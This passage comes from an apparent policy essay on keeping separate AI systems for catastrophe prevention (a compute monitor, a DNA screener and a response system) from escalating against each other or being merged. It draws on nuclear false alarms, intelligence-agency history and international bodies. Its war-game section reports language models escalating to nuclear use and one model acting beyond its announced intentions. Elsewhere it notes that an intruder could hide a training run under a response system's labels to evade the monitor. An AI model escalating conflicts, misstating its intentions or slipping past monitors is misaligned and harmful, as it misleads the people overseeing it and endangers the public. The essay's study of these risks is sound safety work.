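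In *NORAD False Alarm*, White House aide Odom (1979) passed on an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but within about a minute staff noticed that the warning satellites and radars, which were working normally, had detected nothing. In less than six minutes, they concluded that the attack was false. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, whereas Kimball (2019) says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown had better information, but he was also defending a system he was responsible for.

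On 3 June 1980, a NORAD computer began replacing zeros with twos in routine messages, so it reported 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. The Pentagon blamed a 46-cent chip, though engineers could not make it fail again in tests. NORAD kept the computer running to find the fault, and three days later it produced almost the same warning. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), some crews started their engines again. As in 1979, the satellites and radars showed no attack.

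Journalists asked the Pentagon whether an American alert of this kind might set off a chain reaction if Soviet officers detected it. An unnamed official would not rule this out and said he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. In such a case, the Soviet sensors would have correctly reported a real American alert, even though a false warning had triggered it.

The best-known Soviet false alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had orders to pass such warnings up the chain of command, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. Instead, he reported that the alarm was false. According to Physics Today, he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. These reasons come largely from interviews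 he gave long afterwards. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on cloud tops for missiles, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*. If Petrov had passed the warning on, his superiors would still have had to decide whether to launch, though some accounts say that he prevented a nuclear war.

Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior Soviet intelligence, military and political figures feared, to varying degrees, that a NATO exercise later that autumn was cover for a first strike. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that Soviet nuclear forces went on alert, and quotes an American review's conclusion that the United States might inadvertently have put relations "on a hair trigger".

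In all four false warnings, people could check one source of information against an independent one. Such a check would not have settled the fear about the exercise, because NATO forces really were preparing for something and the Soviet leaders were mistaken about its purpose. An official who checked the monitor's alarm against the data centres' electricity meters would have the same problem, because the meters would show only that the computing was real.

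These cases are also a poor guide to how often human judgement works, because only false alarms that didn't end in nuclear war could be studied afterwards. Scott Sagan argues that officials might have gone further in 1979 or 1980 if relations with the Soviet Union had been worse, or if it had happened to be testing missiles.

### Language models in war games

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) used war games to study whether language models escalate. In each run, eight copies of one model led eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day, the leaders chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and learned what the others had done only after everyone had chosen. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios, one of which began without conflict.

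Military capacity rose on average for every model in every scenario, although nations could disarm, which improved other measures such as political stability. The researchers scored each nation's escalation by weighting its actions by severity. In the scenario without an initial conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in about 7% of its actions.

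*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models, with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash playing the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both leaders announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. The simulation occasionally replaced a leader's action with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

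Every game included nuclear threats. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. After a nuclear threat or attack, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model used any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Full-scale nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two happened when accidents escalated severe choices by GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But only particular scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the story.

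Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time at low levels of conflict. At middle levels, where its announcements mattered most, it went further than announced 70% of the time. Its opponents did not adjust to this.

Neither study provides much evidence about how likely a guardian's systems are to escalate. The models were playing national leaders with conflicting goals, and in Payne's games one side could win only if the other lost. By contrast, a guardian's monitor gains nothing from defeating the response system. The models may also have been imitating writing about crises, which Rivera and colleagues suspect focuses on how nations escalate. They describe their work as a proof of concept and cite other research in which people playing similar games tended to be more cautious. A guardian's systems would also have far fewer actions available, and some of them might be ordinary programs.

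But the games may understate the danger in other ways. They lasted at most 40 turns, whereas a monitor and a response system could exchange thousands of signals a day, giving a rare chain reaction many more chances to start. The results most likely to apply to automated defences are that an opponent cannot tell from an action alone whether it was an accident, and that a model can be cautious in one situation and aggressive in another. To learn more, developers would have to connect the real systems in a closed test network, inject false alarms, and record how far each one spreads.

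### Circuit breakers and delays

A circuit breaker is a rule that stops automatic action once it passes a set limit. During the 2010 crash, a circuit breaker on the exchange that handled the E-mini paused trading for five seconds. According to the regulators' final report, prices then steadied and soon began to recover. But the pause did not cover the separate exchanges that traded shares, where some prices became absurd. The next month, the SEC approved rules requiring every stock exchange to pause trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10% within five minutes.

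The same difference between one market and many appears in Richardson's model. If two systems react to each other at 1.1, one agency alone could stop the race by capping its own system at 10, since the other would then settle at 12. If three systems react to one another at 0.8, capping one at 10 would also stop the growth, but the other two would settle at 45, far above anything their designers intended.

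Stopping a defence is also riskier than stopping a market, because an attacker could trip the circuit breaker with false alarms and then begin the real attack. It would be safer for a tripped breaker to leave existing protections in place and block only new steps that respond to another defence's actions. The response system could still act on direct evidence of an intruder.

A delay gives people time to check an alarm, but it only slows escalation in an unstable pair. With a reaction of 1.1, delaying each system's reactions by one time unit would lengthen the eventual doubling time of the alert levels from about 7 units to about 14. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (Faria and Martynyuk, 2026) proves that delay can even make a stable pair unstable. In its model, each side is slow to stand down as well as slow to react. For damping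 of 1 and a reaction of 0.8, the paper's formula gives about 0.87 time units as the limit on delay for a stable pair. If a system left alone loses about 63% of its alert level in an hour, that limit is 52 minutes. With a longer delay, the two levels rise and fall in growing waves.

If the delay affects only the reactions, the same pair settles no matter how long the delay is. Designers should therefore delay increases that respond to another defence, but let every system stand down immediately.

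### Human approval and defensive signals

Officials who approve large increases in alert level can break the loop, but only if they can find out what caused the alarm. The official in charge of the monitor would need to ask the response system's agency whether it had started the extra servers. A telephone line might be enough. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* documents that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1976 on messages to notify each other of nuclear incidents.

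The systems could also exchange this information automatically. Each server could carry a label recording which system started it, when, and in response to which event, with a digital signature to prevent forgery. Labelling a server "defensive" would be less useful, because that is a claim about intentions. The war games give little reason to trust such claims, and NATO calling its manoeuvres an exercise did not reassure everyone in Moscow. If the monitor subtracted the labelled servers from its estimate of suspicious computing, it would react less strongly. If labels reduced both systems' reactions from 1.1 to 0.3, the systems would settle at about 1.4 instead of growing without limit.

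The event number would also prevent the systems from counting one suspicion many times. The monitor could respond to the first report of event 4127, but not to the scans and servers that followed from it unless they came with new evidence. But an intruder who controlled the response system could hide a training run under its labels. A defence that ignored everything another defence did would never escalate against it, but could not detect this kind of misuse. The monitor should therefore inspect a random sample of labelled servers, even though it would still react to some of the response system's activity.

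| Remedy | What an agency can do alone | What requires authority over all the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | cap its own system's actions | pause every system together and decide when they restart |
| Delay | slow its own system's reactions | stop other agencies from removing their delays |
| Human approval | require an official's consent for its own system's large steps | open the other agencies' records and settle disagreements |
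| Defensive labels | sign its own system's actions | make every system use the labels and penalise false ones |

Agencies could agree on labels and a telephone line by contract, as two hostile governments did. A common circuit breaker would be harder to agree on, because an agency that expects an attack has a strong reason to keep its own system running while the others pause. The safety board proposed for preventing accidents could hold this power if the legislature let it order a pause as well as reject updates. The board would then be a coordinator, but it could only stop the systems from reacting to one another, not direct them against anybody.

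A single guardian would not need such a board for its own modules, since it could keep one record of the scans and servers it had started. It would still have the same problem with the automated defences of companies and other governments, which it could not inspect or pause.

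## Whether separated agencies stay separate after a failure

If separate AI systems for preventing catastrophes missed an attack or caused an escalation, a government might merge them under one office. The best evidence on how likely this is comes from security agencies. Governments have tended to separate these agencies after abuses and join them after attacks, and the United States did both within thirty years.

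### The separation of the 1970s

The 1947 law that created the CIA denied it police powers and any role in internal security. Domestic intelligence belonged to the FBI. *Counterterrorism Evolves*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, traces that work to the 1930s, when President Roosevelt ordered the FBI to investigate foreign-inspired subversion. The work kept growing under FBI director J. Edgar Hoover, who felt accountable only to the president. By the 1960s the CIA and Army intelligence were helping the FBI inside the United States, sometimes on doubtful legal grounds.

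Journalists and official inquiries exposed the results in the 1970s. From 1956 to 1971 the FBI had run a covert programme against domestic organisations and later against dissidents, and it had spied on Martin Luther King Jr. The CIA had run its own domestic operation, CHAOS, which the AARC Public Library describes as a violation of the agency's charter. The 1947 law had not prevented this, which made it an example of what Madison called parchment barriers. The Rockefeller Commission, appointed by President Ford, called some of the CIA's domestic activities "plainly unlawful" and found that presidents had directly or indirectly ordered some of what it investigated. The Senate's Church Committee published the fullest account, *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976).

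Two reforms followed. In 1976 Attorney General Edward Levi issued guidelines for domestic security investigations, partly to head off calls for stronger regulation. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which required a court to review surveillance of foreign agents in the United States. The courts read the act as allowing such surveillance only if its "primary purpose" was foreign intelligence, to keep investigators from using it to avoid the stricter rules for criminal warrants.

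In 1983, a later attorney general loosened the guidelines, without needing a vote in Congress, to encourage closer investigation of possible terrorists.

### How a limited rule became a wall

The Justice Department took the court rulings to mean that prosecutors could learn what FISA surveillance had found but could not direct it. In the following years, officials turned this modest rule into something much broader, which people came to call "the wall." The 9/11 Commission describes several steps:

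1. In 1995 the attorney general issued procedures that required the FBI to share intelligence with prosecutors, but regulated how.
2. A Justice Department office made itself the only channel for this information, although the procedures gave it no such role. It threatened to stop taking the FBI's surveillance requests to court if anyone went around it.
3. FBI agents came to believe that they could not share FISA information with agents on criminal cases, even colleagues on the same squad. The procedures did not cover sharing between agents at all.
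4. Some then believed that criminal investigators could receive no intelligence of any kind, even if it had nothing to do with FISA.

The FBI's deputy director had told agents that too much sharing could end their careers, and nobody faced a comparable penalty for sharing too little. Three separate reviews between 1999 and 2001 found that people were routinely ignoring the intent of the 1995 procedures.

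A guardian's agencies could have the same incentives. If officials can be fired for sending a DNA customer's name to the response system's agency but not for withholding a warning, they will probably keep the agencies more separate than the law requires, and the next attack will then look like a failure of the separation itself.

### What officials failed to share

Khalid al Mihdhar and Nawaf al Hazmi were two of the September 11 hijackers. The CIA learned in January 2000 that Mihdhar had an American visa, and in March that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. It did not put either man on the State Department's watchlist or tell the FBI. In the summer of 2001, a CIA official asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to review the old material in her free time, and in August she realised what it meant. The FBI began looking for Mihdhar, but marked the request "routine", which gave the New York office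 30 days to respond.

An agent investigating the bombing of the American warship *USS Cole* wanted to join the search for Mihdhar. An analyst at headquarters told him that the wall forbade it because he worked on criminal cases. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The System Was Blinking Red*, the analyst was wrong. The agent could have searched for Mihdhar as part of the *Cole* case, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, had approved passing its information to him. The search went instead to one agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead. That agent was still sending an inquiry to Los Angeles on September 11.

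This and other episodes contain two kinds of failure, which the commissioners' account makes it possible to separate.

| Episode | What the division contributed | What officials failed to do with the access they had |
|---|---|---|
| Visas, early 2000 | The CIA watched foreign travel and the FBI watched people in the United States. | The CIA could have used the watchlist or told the FBI. |
| A CIA–FBI meeting, June 2001 | NSA reports on Mihdhar carried a warning not to share them with criminal investigators without permission. A CIA analyst thought he could not answer questions about CIA information. | The analyst knew about the visa, but nobody asked him what he knew and he did not volunteer it. |
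| The search, August 2001 | The rules were complicated enough to confuse everyone involved. | Criminal investigators could legally have taken part. |
| An FBI agent's warning about flight schools, July 2001 | Little, since the warning stayed inside the FBI. | Managers to whom he had addressed it did not see it until after the attacks. |
| The no-fly list | The aviation regulator's list had 12 names, while the State Department's watchlist had about 60,000. | The regulator had access to some of the larger list but apparently found it too difficult to use. |

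The 9/11 Commission also lists ten missed opportunities to disrupt the plot. In five of them, the main problem was that information did not reach the FBI investigators who needed it. Four others arose mainly inside either the CIA or the FBI, and in the last, both agencies failed to connect particular suspects with the general warnings of an attack. Merging the two agencies might have helped with the first group. It would have done much less for the flight-school warning, which failed to spread within the FBI even though the FBI already had a single director.

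In the weeks before the year 2000, the FBI and the intelligence agencies shared far more information than usual, even though the wall was already in place. Jordan had arrested a group planning bombings, and an American customs agent had caught a man bringing explosives across the Canadian border. The agencies suddenly began sending information to airport managers and local police, some of whom had never received anything like it. But the sharing lasted only a few weeks, when nearly everyone was worried, and it does not show that the same agencies could have kept it up for years.

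The commissioners did not think better information sharing would have been enough. They compared the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe drugs, with no attending physician to make sure they work as a team. This is a good argument for a coordinator, but it does not show that the agencies should be merged.

### Reorganisation after the attacks

Within seven weeks Congress had amended FISA so that foreign intelligence had to be only "a significant purpose" of surveillance. In November 2002 a special appeals court held that the original act had never required the wall.

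That month Congress also created the Department of Homeland Security from 22 existing agencies, including the Coast Guard, customs and the federal emergency-management agency. This was the largest merger, but it left out the FBI and the CIA, the two agencies whose failures matter most in the story of Mihdhar and Hazmi. Congress approved it about 20 months before the 9/11 Commission reported.

*How to Do It?*, part of the 9/11 Commission's final report of July 2004, recommended a national intelligence director, with a staff of several hundred, and a National Counterterrorism Center. The center would combine intelligence from every agency, plan joint operations and assign the tasks, but the agencies would carry them out. The commissioners warned that the center might "concentrate too much power in one place", and wanted a law or executive order to define its authority. President Bush established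 it by executive order on 27 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 9/11 Commission and a National Counterterrorism Center*. In December Congress wrote both the center and the position of director into law, and barred the center's head from directing the execution of operations.

Such a center would be more restrained than a single guardian. It could read the findings of all three systems and propose that the response system isolate a network, but the agency in charge of the response system would have to give the command. The Defense Department also kept its intelligence agencies, which accounted for about 80% of American intelligence spending. The reforms weakened the barriers to sharing information much more than the barriers to taking action.

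### The case against centralising

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and one of the best-known critics of the 2004 reforms, argued in *Preventing Surprise Attacks* (2005) that the 9/11 Commission's recommendations did not follow from its own history of the attacks. Surprise attacks succeed for many reasons that reorganisation cannot remove, such as the number of possible targets and the cost of responding to every warning. He thought centralisation would add layers of management and reduce the competition between agencies that exposes mistakes. He also thought the attacks justified separating domestic intelligence from the FBI, in an agency modelled on Britain's MI5, because he doubted that an organisation devoted to arrests could do patient intelligence work well.

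In *The Architecture of Smart Intelligence* (2006), the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell describes a trade-off between unifying agencies and keeping them redundant. A unified agency can avoid duplicated work and is easier to hold responsible. Overlapping agencies can catch what another has missed, but they cost more and may each leave a problem to the others. The effect on liberty is also uncertain, because one powerful agency may be dangerous, but several agencies watching the same people may intrude on them more. Weighing these effects seems a better way to design a guardian than asking whether unity is good in general. Two DNA screeners that check the same orders have a clear advantage over one, but two response systems that can isolate the same hospital may not.

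Fusion centres offer some evidence on what pooling achieves. These are state and local offices where police and federal officials combine information, and the Department of Homeland Security helped pay for them after 2001. In 2012 a Senate subcommittee examined over a year of intelligence reports that federal officers had sent from the centres. It found that many were late, of poor quality or unrelated to terrorism, and that some threatened people's civil liberties. It could not identify any terrorist plot that the reports had helped to disrupt. The department could only estimate how much it had spent on the centres, with figures ranging from $289 million to $1.4 billion. Department officials called the findings out of date and said the investigators had misunderstood the centres' work.

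The subcommittee did not test whether separate offices would have done better, and even good centres may rarely prevent attacks. But its findings count against the assumption that connecting agencies strengthens the evidence. The 9/11 Commission had complained that each agency's incentives discouraged sharing. If officials score a DNA screener on how many warnings it passes on, it may pass on too many.

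### Germany keeps its agencies apart

Germany separated its police from its domestic intelligence service after the Nazi secret police had combined spying with arrest and imprisonment. In 1949 the Western Allies allowed the new state to have an office to collect information about subversion, but barred the office from having police authority. German law still denies police powers to the intelligence service that grew out of that office.

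Several of the September 11 hijackers had lived in Hamburg, which gave Germany reason to reconsider keeping its security agencies separate. It created a joint counter-terrorism centre in Berlin in 2004 and a shared database of suspects in 2006, but did not merge the agencies. An official who searches the database sees basic identifying facts about a person and usually has to ask the agency that supplied the record for anything more. This arrangement is similar to the referral messages suggested earlier for the guardian.

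In 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court accepted the database in principle but found parts of the law unconstitutional, including rules that could add people with only distant links to suspects. The court reasoned that intelligence services may gather information on much weaker grounds than the police, partly because the services cannot use force. If the services shared that information freely, the police could act on evidence they would not have been allowed to collect themselves. The court therefore allowed the agencies to exchange data for operational use only in exceptional cases, where an especially important public interest justified it. It took a similar approach to police analysis software in 2023.

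The separation also survived an attack. In December 2016 a man drove a truck into a Berlin Christmas market and killed 12 people. Officials had discussed him several times at the joint centre before the attack. The next month the interior minister proposed transferring the domestic intelligence work of Germany's 16 states to the federal service. The state governments, which would have lost their own offices, rejected the idea. But Germany has not suffered an attack as deadly as September 11, so it is hard to know whether the states would have resisted after one.

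### A smaller coordinator and wider access to data

The office of the American intelligence director grew to about 2,000 staff by early 2025, well above the several hundred the commissioners had imagined. MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs* reports that the director, Tulsi Gabbard, announced a plan in August 2025 to cut the office by nearly half. Tom Cotton, the chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed limiting it to 650 full-time employees. By the summer of 2026 the office was little more than half its former size, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*.

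This is good evidence that a central office created after a disaster can shrink again. It could shrink quickly partly because much of its staff was on loan from the CIA and other agencies. In one round of cuts, the office fired 6 people and sent 45 back to their home agencies (CBS News, *ODNI under Pulte fires 6 staff, sends 45 back to home agencies*, 2026). Supporters of the cuts say the office had become bloated. Julia Curlee, a former White House intelligence official, told The Spokesman-Review that it seemed to have been a convenient target for punishing the "deep state".

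However, shrinking the coordinator does not necessarily make the agencies more separate. Gabbard's plan also moved the main functions of three specialised centers, including one for counterproliferation and biosecurity, into other parts of the office. The cuts largely spared the counterterrorism center and did not restore the old limits on sharing.

By contrast, an executive order of March 2025 directed agencies to eliminate "information silos" by giving officials chosen by the president or agency heads full access to unclassified records, data and software, to find waste and fraud. It also called for federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. The order did not abolish any agency, and no attack had prompted it. For a guardian, such broad access may be a more realistic danger than a merger after a pandemic, because a government could leave three agencies in place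 while letting the same officials search all their records to save money.

On 4 October 2026 President Trump chose Jay Clayton, who had been intelligence director for two months, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force." KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) reports that the force will coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, operators of critical infrastructure and others. It also includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's research chief. The force has 120 days to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*.

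The same person now coordinates both American intelligence and the government's approach to AI, although the task force is not an operating agency and the announcement does not merge any monitoring systems. He also has a strong interest in speed, and told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *Trump names national intelligence chief*, 2026). If his office also supervised a compute monitor, he would have to decide whether to report violations by companies he wanted to win.

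### Features that help a separation last

The legal form of a separation affects whether it survives a disaster, but a statute alone offers limited protection. An attorney general could revise the Levi guidelines without Congress, and Congress needed only seven weeks to amend FISA. A German government wanting to pool police and intelligence data, by contrast, has to satisfy a court that has already ruled on the question. The two countries have different histories, so the difference in law may explain only part of the difference in outcome.

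Agencies are probably even more likely to stay separate if a merger needs the consent of somebody who would lose from it. The German states had their own offices to defend, and the American defense secretary controlled most of the intelligence budget. Three guardian agencies under one minister would have no such protection. If an association of laboratories partly owned the screener, the government would have to get the association's agreement or openly take the screener away from it.

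Separated agencies also need an authorised way to share information in an emergency. The wall had one, but too few people understood it. A rule for the guardian could require the screener's agency to send the account name and time of any suspicious order to the response system's agency within ten minutes, and forbid it to send anything else without a court's permission. Officials could practise this in drills, and the law could punish failure to send a required warning as well as improper sharing. People who can exchange the few facts they need will have less reason to demand access to everything.

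A government should find out what went wrong before it reorganises. The law could allow an emergency merger for 90 days but forbid a permanent one until an independent inquiry had established whether a rule prevented the agencies from sharing the evidence, whether they could have shared it but failed to, and whether one of them already had enough evidence to act. Only a rule that prevented sharing would be a strong reason to weaken the separation. Legislators may still vote for a merger to be seen to respond, but the inquiry would make it harder to blame the whole failure on the separation.

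### Merging software

Combining agencies is slow. Creating the Department of Homeland Security took a major act of Congress, and the agencies it combined had different buildings, pay systems and habits. A government that owns three AI systems might be able to combine them just by issuing new credentials or replacing all three with one general model. Nobody would have to relocate or accept a new boss, so fewer people would object, and the public might not notice.

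Experience with older software doesn't clearly show how hard it is to join separate systems. The 9/11 Commission thought the technology for a shared network already existed and that the legal and policy questions were harder. Yet in 2005 the FBI abandoned a new case-management system meant only for its own use, after spending about $170 million on it. Old databases often describe the same person in incompatible ways. Language models can read records in many formats, so systems built on them will probably be much easier to join than the FBI's were.

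Merged AI systems may be harder to separate again than merged agencies. The intelligence director's office could send borrowed staff back to the CIA, but a general model trained on all three duties has no separate parts to send back. Officials can delete the combined database, though they may not find every copy. If the old monitor and screener have gone without updates for five years, somebody will have to rebuild them before the government can return to separate systems.

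Suppose a serious failure happens about once in ten years and a government merges its systems after 30% of failures. A divided guardian then has a 3% chance of being merged each year. If a merged guardian has a 5% chance of being divided again each year, the guardian will be merged 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5%, of the time in the long run. If difficulty in rebuilding the separate systems lowers the yearly chance of division to 1%, it will be merged 75% of the time. If software also makes merging easier, doubling its yearly chance to 6%, the figure rises to about 86%.

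These rates are invented, but they suggest that making a merger easier to reverse can matter as much as preventing it. A law could require the government to keep the three original systems updated and tested for several years after any merger, and to store their data separately. Maintaining all three would cost more than running one system, and officials looking for waste would point that out.

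## Assigning the systems to separate international institutions

Keeping old systems in reserve would not help much if the government that merged them also controlled the reserve. Another version of the proposal removes the systems from any single government's control by giving each to a different international body. A compute agency might run the monitor, a biosecurity body might run the DNA-order screener, and a body formed by national cyber-defence teams might run the response system. Each body would have its own treaty, so no minister could combine the systems.

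### What separate treaties add

The three bodies would have separate budgets, staff, member states and legal mandates. Changing a treaty usually takes years and the agreement of many governments. Merging two bodies would need the consent of the member states of both, including states that would lose influence.

However, mostly the same governments would own the institutions. Nearly every country belongs to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the treaty banning those weapons, and most of the same countries belong to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. The United Nations' scale of contributions for 2025 to 2027 assigns 22% of the regular budget to the United States and about 20% to China, and the OPCW bases its own scale on this one. If the three new bodies did the same, two governments could reduce all three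 budgets at once. Each country's diplomats at the three bodies would also take instructions from the same foreign ministry. Separate treaties therefore protect well against a merger by one government, but less well against pressure from the two largest contributors.

### Nuclear inspectors after Iraq

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors mainly checked nuclear material that governments had declared, at declared sites. They regularly visited Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider access to Iraq, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, in buildings that routine inspections didn't cover.

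The IAEA's powers grew in two ways. In 1992 its governing board affirmed that existing agreements allowed the agency to request special inspections of undeclared sites. In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which covers measures that needed new legal authority. A state that accepts the protocol must declare much more about its nuclear research, uranium mines and equipment factories. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take samples.

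The protocol was an authorised revision, because it binds only states that accept it. More than 140 have done so, but Argentina, Brazil and Egypt have not. The board's 1992 decision is harder to classify. The agreements' wording supported the decision, because they covered all the nuclear material in a country, but inspectors had followed a narrower practice for about twenty years. In 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites in North Korea, based partly on American satellite pictures. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

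States' consent made the wider mandate legitimate, but obtaining it was slow and left gaps. The protocol came six years after the discovery in Iraq, and states then had to ratify it one by one. If a DNA screener's developers had to wait that long for each new kind of record, the screener would fall far behind the people trying to evade it.

### Naming the attackers in Syria

The OPCW's powers grew over the objections of some members. At first, its investigators in Syria could establish whether somebody had used chemical weapons, but not who had done so. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint UN and OPCW team to identify those responsible. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate in 2017, after the team blamed the Syrian government for several attacks.

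In June 2018 the OPCW's member states voted 82 to 24 to let its staff identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria, exceeding the two-thirds majority they needed. Russia argued that this power belonged to the Security Council and that the OPCW could acquire it only by amending its treaty. A single negative vote can defeat an amendment, so if Russia's reading had prevailed, Russia could have blocked the change alone. Supporters replied that the treaty already let members act on compliance. In 2020 the team set up after the vote concluded that the Syrian air force had carried out three chemical attacks in 2017.

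The members followed their voting rules, so this was closer to authorised revision than to mandate expansion, though a state under investigation had voted against it. The new power was also limited, since the team could name those responsible but could not arrest or punish anyone. For a guardian's agencies, a two-thirds vote might be enough to let a monitor publish a new kind of finding, but letting the response system isolate a new kind of network should require the consent of the countries where those networks are.

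### How UNSCOM served national intelligence

After the Gulf War, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) was responsible for finding and destroying Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. It had no aircraft or codebreakers of its own. The United States lent it U-2 spy planes, and many of its inspectors remained on their governments' payrolls.

Iraq hid weapons from the inspectors, so UNSCOM began to intercept Iraqi communications to find out how. The security services that hid the weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so the intercepts were useful to a government that wanted to overthrow him. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used the inspections for its own intelligence. According to the *Washington Post*, American agents had also hidden antennas in the equipment for UNSCOM's monitoring cameras and listened to the Iraqi military without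 telling UNSCOM. American officials said their help was meant for disarmament. Much of the reporting relied on unnamed officials, but Rolf Ekéus, UNSCOM's first chairman, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspections for purposes beyond the mandate.

This expanded UNSCOM's mandate in practice, though nobody voted for the change and the written mandate stayed the same. It happened because the inspectors depended on a government that had a second use for what they found. UNSCOM's successor employed its inspectors as UN staff, and its head, Hans Blix, wanted governments to give the inspectors intelligence without receiving any in return.

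A body that ran the compute monitor would be at least as dependent. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to *The Standard*'s *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The body would have to do nearly all its work in those two countries, and might well rent its computers and foundation model from one of them. It could at least keep its records on machines it owned and let technicians from several countries inspect the software together.

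### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no verification body. A support unit of about four people helps member states with meetings and paperwork, whereas the OPCW has around 500 staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a breach of the convention, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and no inspector had the right to inspect the site. Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility in 1992.

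Governments negotiated an inspection protocol from 1995 until 2001. The United States then rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch cheats and would endanger the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. DNA companies would probably object in the same way to an international body that read their customer records.

A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council. Russia did this in 2022 with allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, but only Russia and China voted for an investigation. Without an international inspectorate, there is no risk of one expanding its mandate, but the work is left to national intelligence agencies, whose mandates are much wider. Governments have failed for decades to agree on such an institution, and the DNA screener would have to wait until they build one.

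### One forum or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp use the history of other international agreements to compare a single AI organisation with several. A central body can have more political power, and governments can take part more cheaply because they need to staff only one set of meetings. But it can be slow to create and to adapt, and it has to choose between strict rules and a large membership. Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be useful, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

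They mainly discuss how governments make rules. Several bodies may agree on rules faster than one large body would, but respond more slowly in an emergency because they have to consult one another. The coherence condition also favours the narrow proposal to some extent. Computing, DNA and network attacks involve different experts and companies, so it is reasonable to divide the rule-making among three bodies, even if they would handle emergencies poorly.

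Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with no clear hierarchy a regime complex. Robert Keohane and David Victor argued in 2011 that such a set could deal with climate change more flexibly than one comprehensive treaty. Overlap also allows forum shopping, in which states take an issue to whichever body is likely to favour them. In *Regime Shifting* (2004), Laurence Helfer describes how industrialised countries moved negotiations over intellectual property from a UN agency to trade talks, where they had more leverage. Developing countries later took their objections to bodies dealing with health, biodiversity and human rights.

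If the monitor reported that a biotechnology company was training an unlicensed model, the company's government could claim that the case belonged to the biosecurity body, where the government had more allies. It could also stay out of the stricter body. The chemical weapons treaty discourages countries from staying out by restricting trade in certain chemicals with those that have not joined. A compute treaty could similarly restrict sales of advanced chips, though this would have little effect on a country that makes its own.

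### What exists in late 2026

None of the international AI bodies that exist now could run a guardian duty. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance. The panel writes one "non-prescriptive" summary report a year, the dialogue lasts up to two days, and neither may deal with military AI. All 193 member states could attend the first dialogue in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that the panel's co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence.

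The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* links the name change to a new focus on the science of testing. Members met in Seoul this year to discuss that science, according to the British institute, UK AISI (2026). Some of the institutes test models themselves, but the network has no inspectors and cannot order anybody to stop anything. China is not a member and is instead promoting a World AI Cooperation Organization. By August, 29 countries had signed its founding agreement, as Tanner and colleagues note. Governments can therefore already choose between forums, even though none yet has powers that a government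 would want to avoid.

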